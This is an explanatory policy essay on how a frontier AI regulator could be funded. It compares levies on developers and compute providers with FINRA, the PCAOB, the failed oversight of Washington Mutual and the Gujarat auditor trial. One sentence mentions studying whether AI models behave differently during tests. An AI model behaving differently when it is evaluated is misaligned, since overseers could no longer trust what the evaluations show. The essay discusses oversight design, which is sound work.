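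He also argues that the charge "dilutes any single developer's funding leverage". This is partly right, though the effect depends on the developer. Suppose American providers sell $400 billion of computing a year and pass on the full cost of a $100 million levy, which adds 0.025 percent to the price. Firm B from the earlier example, which buys $60 billion of computing, would bear $15 million, compared with $40 million under a levy on training compute. It would also receive no bill from the regulator that it could refuse to pay. It could reduce the regulator's income only by buying less computing or moving its work abroad, and both would be expensive.

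The argument is much weaker for firm A, which both sells computing and develops models. If A supplied 35 percent of the market, it would pay the regulator $35 million a year, more than the $30 million it would owe under a levy on training compute. Its customers would bear most of the cost, but A would still control the payment and could dispute it in court. Cloud computing has few large suppliers, and some of them, including Google, also develop frontier models. A levy on cloud suppliers could have fewer payers than a levy on developers.

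| | Levy on developers' training compute | Levy on compute providers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A pays the regulator | $30 million | $35 million |
| Firm B pays the regulator | $40 million | Nothing |
| Firm B bears in the end | $40 million | $15 million, through higher prices |

The estimate for B assumes that providers can raise prices immediately. A developer with a five-year fixed-price contract would contribute nothing until renewal, unless the contract let the supplier add new taxes and charges. Some large customers might also negotiate the charge away, leaving smaller ones to pay more.

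The law would also have to define a compute provider. Cloud companies serve hospitals and online shops as well as AI developers, so a charge on all their sales would make hospitals and shops pay for AI oversight. A narrower charge on AI computing would require providers to find out what their customers use the machines for, or to treat the use of certain chips as a rough sign of AI work. Developers that own data centers may not sell computing to anyone, so a charge on sales would miss them and give other developers a small reason to build their own data centers. Including them would mean putting a price on the computing they supply to themselves, which raises the same accounting questions as any levy on computing spend.

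The minimum would protect the regulator from a hostile supervisor, and the maximum would protect the industry from a budget that grows without limit. But both are percentages of sales, so they would rise and fall with the market. If the law set them at 0.01 and 0.03 percent, the budget could be between $40 million and $120 million when sales were $400 billion. If sales fell by half after an investment bust, the maximum would drop to $60 million, and a regulator that had been spending $100 million would have to cut its budget by 40 percent while the models already on sale stayed in use. If sales quadrupled to $1.6 trillion, the regulator would have to collect at least $160 million, even if it didn't need the money.

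A minimum set in dollars and adjusted for inflation would better protect the regulator's budget in a bust. Its level would depend on the high cost of staff in this field. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's total compensation. At that rate, 40 engineers would use up the $40 million minimum in this example, leaving nothing for the regulator to buy its own computing power.

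## Industry-funded bodies under government supervision

A *self-regulatory organization* (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member firms under a government supervisor. The members pay dues and usually fill some of the seats on its board. This lets the SRO draw on the industry's knowledge as well as its money, but the firms it oversees can then influence its budget. By contrast, developers that pay New York's levy get no vote on how the state's AI office spends the money.

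### How FINRA raises its money

FINRA, the model for most of the AI proposals, is a not-for-profit organization that, by its own count, oversees more than 3,200 brokerage firms. A brokerage can't choose a gentler regulator, because FINRA is the only one it can register with. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, all from industry fees. That averages about $406,000 per member, though large firms pay far more than small ones.

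FINRA's main dues depend on a firm's gross revenue, the number of people it registers and the volume of securities it sells. FINRA also charges for particular services, such as registering a new broker. Fee changes normally take effect as soon as FINRA files them with the SEC, which then has 60 days to suspend them. Major rule changes must first go through public comment and SEC approval, a process that often takes a few months. FINRA's board adopts the annual budget itself.

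FINRA also keeps the fines it collects. Thomas notes that critics see this as a conflict of interest, since a regulator that spends its fines has a financial reason to impose them. A law creating an AI body could avoid this by sending its fines to the Treasury.

FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm. If all 10 industry governors voted together, they would need only two public governors to join them for a majority of those 22 votes.

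FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority of its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The blog traces the public majority to a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. If its account is right, the SEC could undo a central protection against industry control without a vote in Congress. A law creating an AI body should therefore set the balance between public and industry members on the body's board.

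### Charging the auditors' clients

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Most of its money comes from the companies that use auditors, while the audit firms themselves pay only small registration and annual fees. Brokers and dealers pay a share too. A public company's share depends on its stock-market value:

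a company's fee = the total charged to public companies × (the company's market value ÷ the market value of all paying companies)

If the total is $250 million, a company with 2 percent of the combined market value pays $5 million, regardless of which audit firm it uses or what inspectors find there. An audit firm that resents an inspection has almost no money to withhold. Its clients have less reason to retaliate because they are not being inspected, although they may still want cheap and easy audits.

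The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members and each year approves its budget and main fee. Only two of the five may be, or have been, certified public accountants. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) lists the PCAOB with FINRA as an industry-funded body that writes binding rules for its members. But audit firms have no votes in the PCAOB and don't choose its board, so the two bodies are quite different models for AI oversight.

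A close AI equivalent of the PCAOB would bill the businesses that use frontier models. If 2,000 of them shared a $100 million budget, the average bill would be $50,000. No developer could cut the regulator's income by refusing to pay. The payers would be harder to identify, however. The PCAOB can use a public list of companies and their market values, while an AI regulator would have to get customer lists from the developers. A charge on compute providers would also spread the cost among users, without requiring customer lists.

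### What the 2026 proposals specify about money

In June 2026 Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which the industry would fund and which could pay market-rate salaries. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Google doesn't specify the proportions, how members would divide the cost, or who would approve the budget. Developers could also hire independent auditors to check each year whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The auditors would report to the FARO, but the developers would pay them, so the organization's dues would cover only part of the cost of oversight.

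Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, followed in July with his own essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He writes that a standards body would need "substantial" funding, which would likely come mostly from industry, leaving room for a public contribution. He gives no amount or formula. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

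Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but would later have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. Hassabis doesn't explain who would pay during the voluntary period, when the body would have to hire its first staff and buy its first computing power. If five developers each agreed to give $20 million a year and one left after an unwelcome finding, the body would lose a fifth of its income. Nguyen and colleagues recommend multiyear funding commitments tied to model access, so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either the money or the access.

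The administration's plan is the least clear about funding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. In July, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the proposal, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg found it unclear how the body would be funded or what the SEC would do. Bloomberg described the body as both an "agency" and something similar to FINRA, and its funding could depend on which it is. A federal agency would normally need an appropriation, while a private body could collect dues. The plan would also give Wall Street firms a role in setting safety standards, which raises the question of whether banks would pay too.

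Mark Thomas has published the most detailed design. In his April version, AI developers would pay fees to a self-regulatory organization built from the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, and every member would have a board seat. His July version would charge compute providers instead and let the supervisor approve the budget, an arrangement closer to the PCAOB's than to FINRA's. It would also replace the guaranteed seats with elected ones and have two or three more independent governors than industry governors.

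| Proposal | Who pays | How to divide the cost | Who approves the budget | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Industry | Open | Open | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency |
| Hassabis | Mostly industry | Open | Open | Federal, but no agency named |
| Bessent plan, as reported | Open | Open | Open | SEC |
| Thomas, April | AI developers | Open | Open | A new agency |
| Thomas, July | Compute providers | A percentage of compute spending | The supervisor | A new body built from part of CAISI |

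Thomas thinks the president could start before Congress acts, by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. A compulsory charge would still need a statute, so this early version would presumably rely on voluntary contributions, as Hassabis's would.

### Where the federal plan stands

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised his plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

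On September 29 the White House got a voluntary accord instead. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. They also promised internal controls, internal teams to verify those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors to review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The summary mentions no joint regulator or shared fund, so each company would presumably choose and pay its own auditor.

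Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton knows the FINRA model well because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Bessent is also a member (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). But when the group first met in late October, its task was to consider whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable, which doesn't require a new regulator or new money. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

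The Justice Department created its own task force in November to work with Clayton's group against foreign interference and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). In early December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed an AI version of FINRA among the ideas that people had "floated". The Bessent plan may survive inside the administration, but compulsory membership and dues would need a law, and Democrats will have majorities in both houses of Congress from January.

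### Paying engineers what they could earn elsewhere

The most practical argument for a private body is that it can pay more. The ordinary federal salary scale stops just below $200,000, about a fifth of Thomas's $1 million benchmark for a good AI engineer. At $1 million each, 11 engineers would use up CAISI's whole 2026 budget, leaving nothing for computers. An SRO with 12 members could employ 60 engineers at an average cost of $5 million per member, a very small expense for a frontier developer.

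In principle, a public agency could do this too. Congress already lets the SEC and the main bank regulators set salaries above the ordinary federal scale, and several bank regulators fund themselves through assessments. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an AI agency industry funding and freedom to set pay, but he doubts it would ever let civil servants earn $1 million. He is probably right, since none of the financial regulators pays anything close to that. The pay argument therefore depends on what Congress would allow, and it is weaker if an agency can attract good people with $300,000 and interesting work.

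High salaries also don't guarantee that staff will be loyal to the SRO. AI developers often give senior engineers much of their pay in shares. An engineer who moved to the SRO and kept those shares would have a financial interest in the models they tested, but requiring them to sell could make recruitment harder. Thomas would also borrow developers' employees for the committees that draft rules. He expects the full-time staff to become loyal to the SRO, which seems plausible if they stay long enough. Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules so that testers don't use the job mainly to get hired by a frontier company.

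### Growing quickly, and staying quick

An SRO can also grow faster than an agency. In June 2026, NIST was preparing its budget request for 2028, but a body with FINRA's powers that needed more computing power that month could file a higher fee right away and start collecting it soon afterward. An SRO can also change its rules quickly. Thomas would let an AI SRO update its tests at once and allow the supervisor to suspend the change later. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) backed the idea for the same reason, a year after the newspaper published a case for abolishing SROs.

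Another argument for the model is that regulating through agencies is getting harder. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an academic article, points to recent Supreme Court decisions that make federal rules easier to challenge and give agencies less room to interpret statutes. It concludes that these conditions will push AI governance toward industry self-regulation with a federal backstop.

History suggests that SROs become slower over time. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the 1934 securities law left exchanges largely to govern themselves, while the SEC held its powers in reserve. After self-regulation fell short, Congress gave the SEC more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions in 1975. Courts have also pushed for closer supervision. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably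 could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Cato argues that an AI body with power over billion-dollar products would face even stronger demands for supervision, and that each approval and appeal would take away some of the speed that justified creating it.

Closer supervision also costs public money, because the supervisor needs staff who can judge technical rules. In most of these proposals, the supervisor would be an ordinary federal department or agency. During a shutdown, the SRO could keep paying its engineers to write rules, but a supervisor with most of its staff furloughed couldn't approve them. Industry dues would free the system from annual appropriations only if they also paid for the supervisor.

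Cato would divide the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency with expertise in the field. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a common minimum standard. Cato offers no funding plan for these bodies. The same dozen or so developers might have to pay for several sets of offices and managers, and the bodies would compete for the same few specialists. Cato also favors competition among evaluators, which it acknowledges could let developers look for the most lenient one.

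### Distance from the president

In 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and her challenge reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to Thomas, the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will after that case. An AI commission with fixed terms and members from both parties, such as the one ControlAI proposes, would therefore have much less protection than it once would have. Thomas would instead make the SRO independent. Its board members would not be government officials, so the president couldn't fire them. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove a member.

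The president could still control the supervisor. In Thomas's design, the supervisor approves the SRO's rules and budget and can veto the board's choices for new members. A president who disliked a finding could tell the supervisor to reject next year's budget, and could replace its head if it refused. Trump has openly spoken for the SEC, which the Bessent plan would put in charge. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, he announced that the SEC's chairman would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately explained how.

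Some of Thomas's other proposals would limit the damage. The supervisor would have to give reasons when it wrote or edited a rule, courts could review disputes, and the minimum charge on computing would keep some money coming in. The SRO would be better protected than CAISI, whose directors the administration can appoint and remove as it wishes. But it would be less protected than the phrase "beyond presidential removal power" might suggest.

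Congress could abolish FINRA. A House bill, the Restoring Accountability in Market Supervision Act, would transfer its rulemaking, examination and enforcement powers to the SEC. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reported in March 2026 that the bill had seen little action. One obstacle is that the SEC, which lost hundreds of employees in 2025, would have to take over thousands of examinations a year that industry fees now fund.

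### The credit-rating comparison

Nguyen and colleagues think the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators is the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis. A company or bank that wanted to sell bonds paid an agency to rate them. If one agency was too strict, the seller could take its business to another. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

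That system was dangerous because the seller both paid for the rating and chose who gave it. Under a compulsory SRO, developers would still pay but, like brokerages, could not choose their regulator. The parallel is much closer when developers hire their own auditors, as they would under Google's near-term plan and presumably under the September accord. It also fits a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers. As Ramzanali and Lenhart describe the leaked text, it would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

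A self-regulatory organization with a dozen members could still depend heavily on each of them. An average FINRA member supplies about 0.03 percent of FINRA's budget, while each member of an AI body with 12 equal payers would supply more than 8 percent. Thomas accepts that so small a membership concentrates power, but argues that it also lets a supervisor watch 12 developers far more closely than 3,000 brokers. Bernie Madoff was able to hide his investment fraud among thousands of firms for decades.

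The usual response to concerns about industry control is to give the board an independent majority. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which members meant to represent the public develop different conflicts of interest over time and pull the board away from public priorities. FINRA's industry governors would need only two such members on their side to form a majority.

Thomas's method of choosing independent governors could make this worse. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, but each would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, because Thomas wants people whom both sides respect. On a board with five industry governors and eight independents, any three industry governors could block every strict candidate, and staggered terms would give them a new chance to do so every year or two.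 It would be safer to let the sitting independents choose their successors, subject to the supervisor's veto.

### What stands behind the private body

Graham Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, accepts that an SRO could be part of AI regulation but not the whole of it. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Elizabeth Wilkins (2026) goes further in *Fear Itself*, also written for the institute, rejecting industry self-regulation in favor of democratic oversight in which workers and civil society take part.

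FINRA enforces laws that Congress wrote, as well as its own rules, and the SEC can act if FINRA doesn't. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because of this arrangement. Federal law has no comparable body of rules for frontier AI. A self-regulatory organization for AI created now would have to write most of the standards it enforced, and the companies that funded it would have seats on its board.

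FINRA has a mixed reputation, even though the SEC supervises it. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that FINRA is moving some firms from an examination every four years to one every six. That may be sensible for low-risk firms, but it shows that a well-funded regulator can still choose to examine less. However, the head of a financial technology company told The Daily Upside that the advisers and brokers he hears from would rather answer directly to the SEC, because it has fewer rules. If that view is typical, FINRA's members don't feel that they have captured their regulator.

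To address the criticism that an SRO would be weak, Thomas proposes a government supervisor that can act on its own. The supervisor could ask the SRO for a rule on a particular danger by a deadline, and impose its own rule if the response was late or inadequate. It could also punish the SRO for failing to enforce its rules, or take action against a developer directly. Thomas expects developers to help because each would want the regulator to scrutinize its rivals. That incentive is weaker when a rule would cost every member money, which is when the threat of government action matters most.

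Thomas and Steele disagree less on this point than they first appear to, because both want a statute and a public agency behind the private body. Their objections to purely voluntary arrangements apply to the September accord and to the first stage of Hassabis's plan. Those objections are less decisive against Thomas's full design, but that design works only if the supervisor has enough engineers of its own to tell when the SRO's rules are too weak. The supervisor would also have to offer those engineers competitive pay within a government budget.

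## When paying firms gain leverage over a regulator

A common objection to making AI developers pay for their own regulator is that they will end up controlling it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The regulator's budget depends heavily on what one firm pays.
2. The firm can reduce or stop its payments.
3. The officials who make decisions about the firm care about the budget.
4. Their decisions therefore shift in the firm's favor.

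If any one of these is false, the firm may still have influence, but not because it pays.

### A large share matters only if the firm can leave

One way to estimate how much a harsh finding would cost a regulator is:

expected loss = the firm's annual payment × the added chance that it stops paying × the fraction of the payment the regulator can't replace

In the earlier example of a levy on training compute, firm B pays $40 million of the regulator's $100 million budget. If a harsh finding made B 10 percentage points more likely to leave, and the regulator could recover half of the missing money from other developers, the finding would cost the regulator $2 million on average. FINRA's average member pays about $406,000, so under the same assumptions FINRA would lose about $20,000, a negligible share of its $1.3 billion budget.

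The regulator's expected loss from being strict depends on how much strictness raises the chance that B leaves. If B was going to leave anyway, the regulator gains nothing by being lenient. If the law requires B to pay and B can't realistically leave, the expected loss is close to zero, even though B supplies two-fifths of the budget. Having few payers is therefore much less dangerous under a compulsory levy than under voluntary contributions. B could still dispute its bill in court or lobby the legislature to cut the levy, but both take time.

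Cost recovery also limits the damage when a firm leaves, because the remaining firms make up the missing money, but this works only if they can't leave too. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated American savings institutions known as thrifts until 2011, was funded by fees from the thrifts it examined. A thrift that disliked the fees or the supervision could convert to a bank and get a different regulator. American Banker reported that OTS had lost money every year since 1998. The number of thrifts had fallen by more than half in about a decade, so OTS had raised its fees, and many thrifts had converted, partly because of the increase. When the fourth-largest thrift, Charter One, became a national bank, OTS reportedly lost $4.2 million a year in fees, and its projected deficit for 2002 grew from $2 million to $5 million.

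### What officials want, and what they can change

Officials don't usually get a bonus when their agency collects more money. They may care about its budget because they want to keep their jobs, hire staff or run a bigger organization, but they also care about their reputations and avoiding blame for a disaster. Senior managers probably worry about the budget more than examiners do, though a large financial reserve should make both groups worry less.

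A regulator's incentives also depend on how far ahead its officials look. A firm that collapses stops paying fees, so a regulator that wants those fees for the next twenty years has a reason to stop the firm from taking reckless risks. Once the firm is in trouble, the same regulator has a reason to postpone any action that might make it collapse.

Officials who want to help a firm need some freedom to do so. A verdict, such as a decision to approve a model or fine its developer, is fairly visible. If a regulator approved a model that had failed a published test, for example, rival developers would complain and staff might leak the results.

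Leverage over *priorities* is harder to notice. A regulator has to decide which reviews come first, how long each may take, and which risks to study outside of any application. Developers often agree on these questions, since they all want quick reviews and few would volunteer to pay for research that might lead to expensive new rules. They don't need to threaten to leave if the regulator regularly negotiates its goals with them, as the FDA does with drug companies. Suppose an AI regulator moves five of its 20 evaluators from studying whether models behave differently during tests to speeding up reviews. No developer would appeal, and the public might never learn what the study would have found.

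### Washington Mutual's fees

Washington Mutual (WaMu) had $307 billion in assets when it collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), relied heavily on its fees. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, WaMu paid OTS at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008. That was 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue, roughly a hundred times what WaMu would have paid if the 765 or so thrifts OTS oversaw in 2009 had all contributed equally. WaMu could also have left OTS by changing its charter, as Charter One had done, and it paid about seven times as much as Charter One.

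OTS was also lenient. Its examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at WaMu and its subprime lender, Long Beach, between 2004 and 2008, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the agency's regulators never discussed an enforcement action among themselves until 2008. OTS rated the bank 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) until February 2008, when it lowered the rating to 3. Its director, John Reich, said OTS almost always imposed a memorandum of understanding at that level, but it did not impose one on WaMu until September, three weeks before the bank failed.

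This leniency affected some of OTS's findings. In 2006 a WaMu official persuaded the agency to downgrade one about the bank's lending from a "criticism" to a "recommendation". A criticism required formal follow-up and could lead to stronger action if the bank didn't fix the problem, while a recommendation was only a secondary concern.

The delays may have done more harm. In October 2006 the federal banking agencies issued guidance on risky mortgages, telling lenders to check that borrowers could afford the payments after a low introductory rate ended. According to WaMu's notes of a meeting that month, OTS said it considered the guidance "flexible". The bank estimated that full compliance would cut its volume of one risky type of mortgage by 33 percent, and its chief risk officer advised waiting until the bank had to act. Six months after the guidance took effect, OTS was still giving thrifts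 more time to comply. WaMu made billions of dollars' worth of these loans in the meantime.

It's much less clear that the fees caused any of this. The Senate report calls it "possible" that OTS went easy on WaMu because the bank was important to its finances and OTS feared losing it to another regulator. James Vanasek, a former chief risk officer at WaMu, wondered whether OTS could have survived the bank's failure, but the report describes his remark as speculation. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations made nine joint findings of fact about the regulators, and none names fees as a cause.

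An email from Reich became the best-known evidence of OTS's attitude. Senator Carl Levin, chairman of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quoted him as calling WaMu's chief executive "my largest constituent". The hearing's exhibit list, in the subcommittee's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), adds the word "assetwise". Reich was describing the bank's size, though that was also the main reason it paid OTS so much.

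Other explanations fit the evidence at least as well. WaMu was profitable until late 2007, and its lead examiner wrote in 2005 that OTS could hardly justify more than "constantly nagging" a bank that wasn't losing money. OTS's standards for judging loan errors were also vague and ten years old. And dependence on fees can't be enough to make a regulator weak. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is also funded by fees, yet two of WaMu's risk officers who had dealt with it found it tougher than OTS.

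Like the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) monitored Washington Mutual (WaMu), but WaMu couldn't avoid the FDIC's insurance premiums by switching from a thrift charter to a bank charter. The FDIC also accepted the rating of 2 until 2008, which suggests that the bank's profits misled both agencies. In the summer of 2008, the FDIC pressed for a downgrade to 4 while OTS resisted. By then the FDIC had its own money at risk, since WaMu's failure could have exhausted its $45 billion insurance fund. No proposal for an AI regulator would make the regulator pay for harm caused by a model it had wrongly approved.

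OTS's leniency also weakened the FDIC's response. Deposit insurance premiums depended partly on OTS's ratings, so WaMu paid less than its risk justified, according to the FDIC OIG's *Hearing on the Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision*. If several AI agencies relied on one regulator's test results, a lenient result could mislead them all. Congress abolished OTS in 2010 and gave its work on thrifts mainly to the OCC, which still charges fees.

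### Comparing more banks

Kisin and Manela (2014) studied fees across many banks, rather than at one failed bank, in the working paper *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. They concluded that banks paying higher fees got more lenient supervision. This is the most direct evidence for the leverage argument, but it is hard to interpret because banks that pay more are usually larger, and larger banks have more lawyers, lobbyists and political friends. A study has to separate the effect of the fee from all of these.

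*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) compares how state and federal supervisors rated the same banks, which was possible because the two take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded ratings about twice as often as state supervisors. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures.

State agencies typically charge these banks for supervision, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve don't charge them examination fees. Agarwal's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), a summary of the research, attributes the state agencies' leniency partly to their reliance on fees. But state supervisors may also have less experienced staff than federal ones, and they have more reason to worry that a crackdown will reduce lending in their own state. The version of the study published in the *Quarterly Journal of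 Economics* in 2014 put more weight on local economic conditions and supervisors' resources than on self-interest. The rotation is good evidence that the choice of supervisor matters, but fees are only one possible reason.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A randomized trial avoids many of these problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to get an annual audit from a private firm that they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system at about half of 473 plants over two years, and published the results in 2013.

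For the plants in the new system, they made several changes:

- They assigned the auditors at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

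Auditors in the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

These effects are large, but nobody can attribute them all to the payment method. An auditor who expects someone to repeat the measurements has a reason to be honest even if the plant pays. The higher fee also mattered, because some plants had been paying too little for an honest audit. Random assignment alone might have achieved much of the improvement, since a plant that can't replace its auditor gains little by controlling the payment. The accuracy bonus started a year later, so its effect is somewhat easier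 to separate. The other changes began together, and no group of plants in the trial got only the central pool.

The old Gujarat system is much more like a developer hiring its own safety auditor than like New York's levy, under which developers can't choose who oversees them. The trial is therefore strong evidence against letting developers both choose and pay their auditors. Lawmakers who allow it anyway could copy the trial's repeat measurements at modest cost. A government team could rerun a random tenth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model and publish how often the results matched.

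### How AI developers could apply pressure

Most private testing of frontier models still depends on the developers' consent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that philanthropy and company payments together fund AI assessment organizations. They warn that auditing could turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate. Auditors could be biased without realizing it.

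The organizations are small, so each contract matters more. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research roughly 15 to 20, and these are two of the best known. If an evaluator with 20 staff had an annual budget of $6 million, a single $2 million contract would supply a third of it.

The paper lists several other sources of funding, including insurers, regulator-run funds, business users of AI, and industry levies. It gives most attention to payment by insurers or regulators. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants an accurate estimate of the risk, but it has less reason to care about harm its policy doesn't cover. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one funding model because there is too little evidence about which works best.

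*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments decide what outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require developers to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. Hadfield and Clark, the second of whom works at Anthropic, expect competition to produce better methods of regulation, but it would also let a developer respond to a strict regulator by hiring another. As a safeguard, governments would audit the private regulators and could withhold licenses from those that missed the required outcomes. This works only if governments can measure safety well enough to identify a lenient regulator before an accident happens.

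| Arrangement | One firm's share of the money | How the firm could stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| OTS and Washington Mutual | 12 to 15 percent | Convert to a bank |
| FINRA | About 0.03 percent on average | Leave the brokerage business |
| New York's AI levy | Probably large, but the formula is undecided | Stop operating in New York, or fall below the revenue threshold |
| Competing private regulators | Possibly large | Hire a different regulator |
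| Auditors that developers choose | Possibly large | Hire a different auditor |
| CAISI | None | It has no payments to stop, but it can withhold its models |

AI developers can threaten to leave more easily than factory owners can, since they can switch off a service in one state or country while keeping it running elsewhere. The threat is more credible in a small market than in the United States or the EU, where a developer would lose a large part of its sales by leaving. It works even if taxpayers pay the regulator's whole budget, because voters and businesses that lose access to a popular model will complain to politicians. If the regulator charges fees, it would also lose the developer's payments, which could be serious for a small jurisdiction with only a few payers.

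Delaying a submission is a weaker threat. Suppose a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue held back a model to deprive the regulator of a $3 million review fee. If the model would have increased sales by just 4 percent, the developer would lose about $3.3 million in revenue for each day of delay. The regulator would still collect the fee eventually, unless the developer never submitted the model. A delay could hurt the regulator if it pushed several fees into the next budget year, but an annual levy or a reserve would solve that problem.

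Withholding access is more serious, because it puts pressure even on testers that taxpayers fund. Brundage and colleagues write that OpenAI and Anthropic had ongoing relationships with outside testers, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to get independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, however, and Meta had not signed when the paper appeared in January 2026. To remove this leverage, the law would have to give the regulator a right to examine models, including those a developer uses only internally.

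### Capture without fees

Supporters of levies can reply that firms also capture agencies they don't pay. Banks, for example, hire people who know the regulators. *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2023) found that nearly one in three US banks had a board member who had worked for a bank regulator or advised one. These banks shifted more of their risk onto the public safety net than other banks did. The researchers attributed this to bias among regulators rather than to officials doing favors in exchange for jobs.

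Firms can also gain leverage through political influence. Werger (2016) linked banks' lobbying and political connections to supervisors' actions against them, and found that influence affected how regulators treated distressed banks. In *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, Barr (2026) warned that the Federal Reserve, where he is a governor, and other banking regulators were weakening their supervision. The Federal Reserve gets most of its money from interest on the securities it owns, so a threat to withhold fees is unlikely to explain the weakening he describes there.

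But capture isn't inevitable. Schneider, Strahan and Yang (2020), in *Bank Stress Testing*, found no evidence that political or regulatory connections affected the results of the Federal Reserve's tests of whether large banks could survive a crisis. The largest trading banks faced the toughest tests. In Europe, the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and charges them a compulsory annual fee. *Supranational supervision* found that local supervisors had favored larger institutions and that central supervision removed this bias, although it also lost some of the information in banks' risk models. A regulator can evidently take money from large firms and still be stricter with them than its predecessor was.

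Dependence on fees can still do harm, because it adds a second source of pressure on a regulator that already faces lobbying. But developers can influence public budgets too, so lawmakers should compare a levy with a real public budget, not with a regulator that nobody can influence. Some protections are useful under either system. For example, Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing jobs, in either direction. Long waiting periods would make it harder to recruit, though, because the field has so few specialists.

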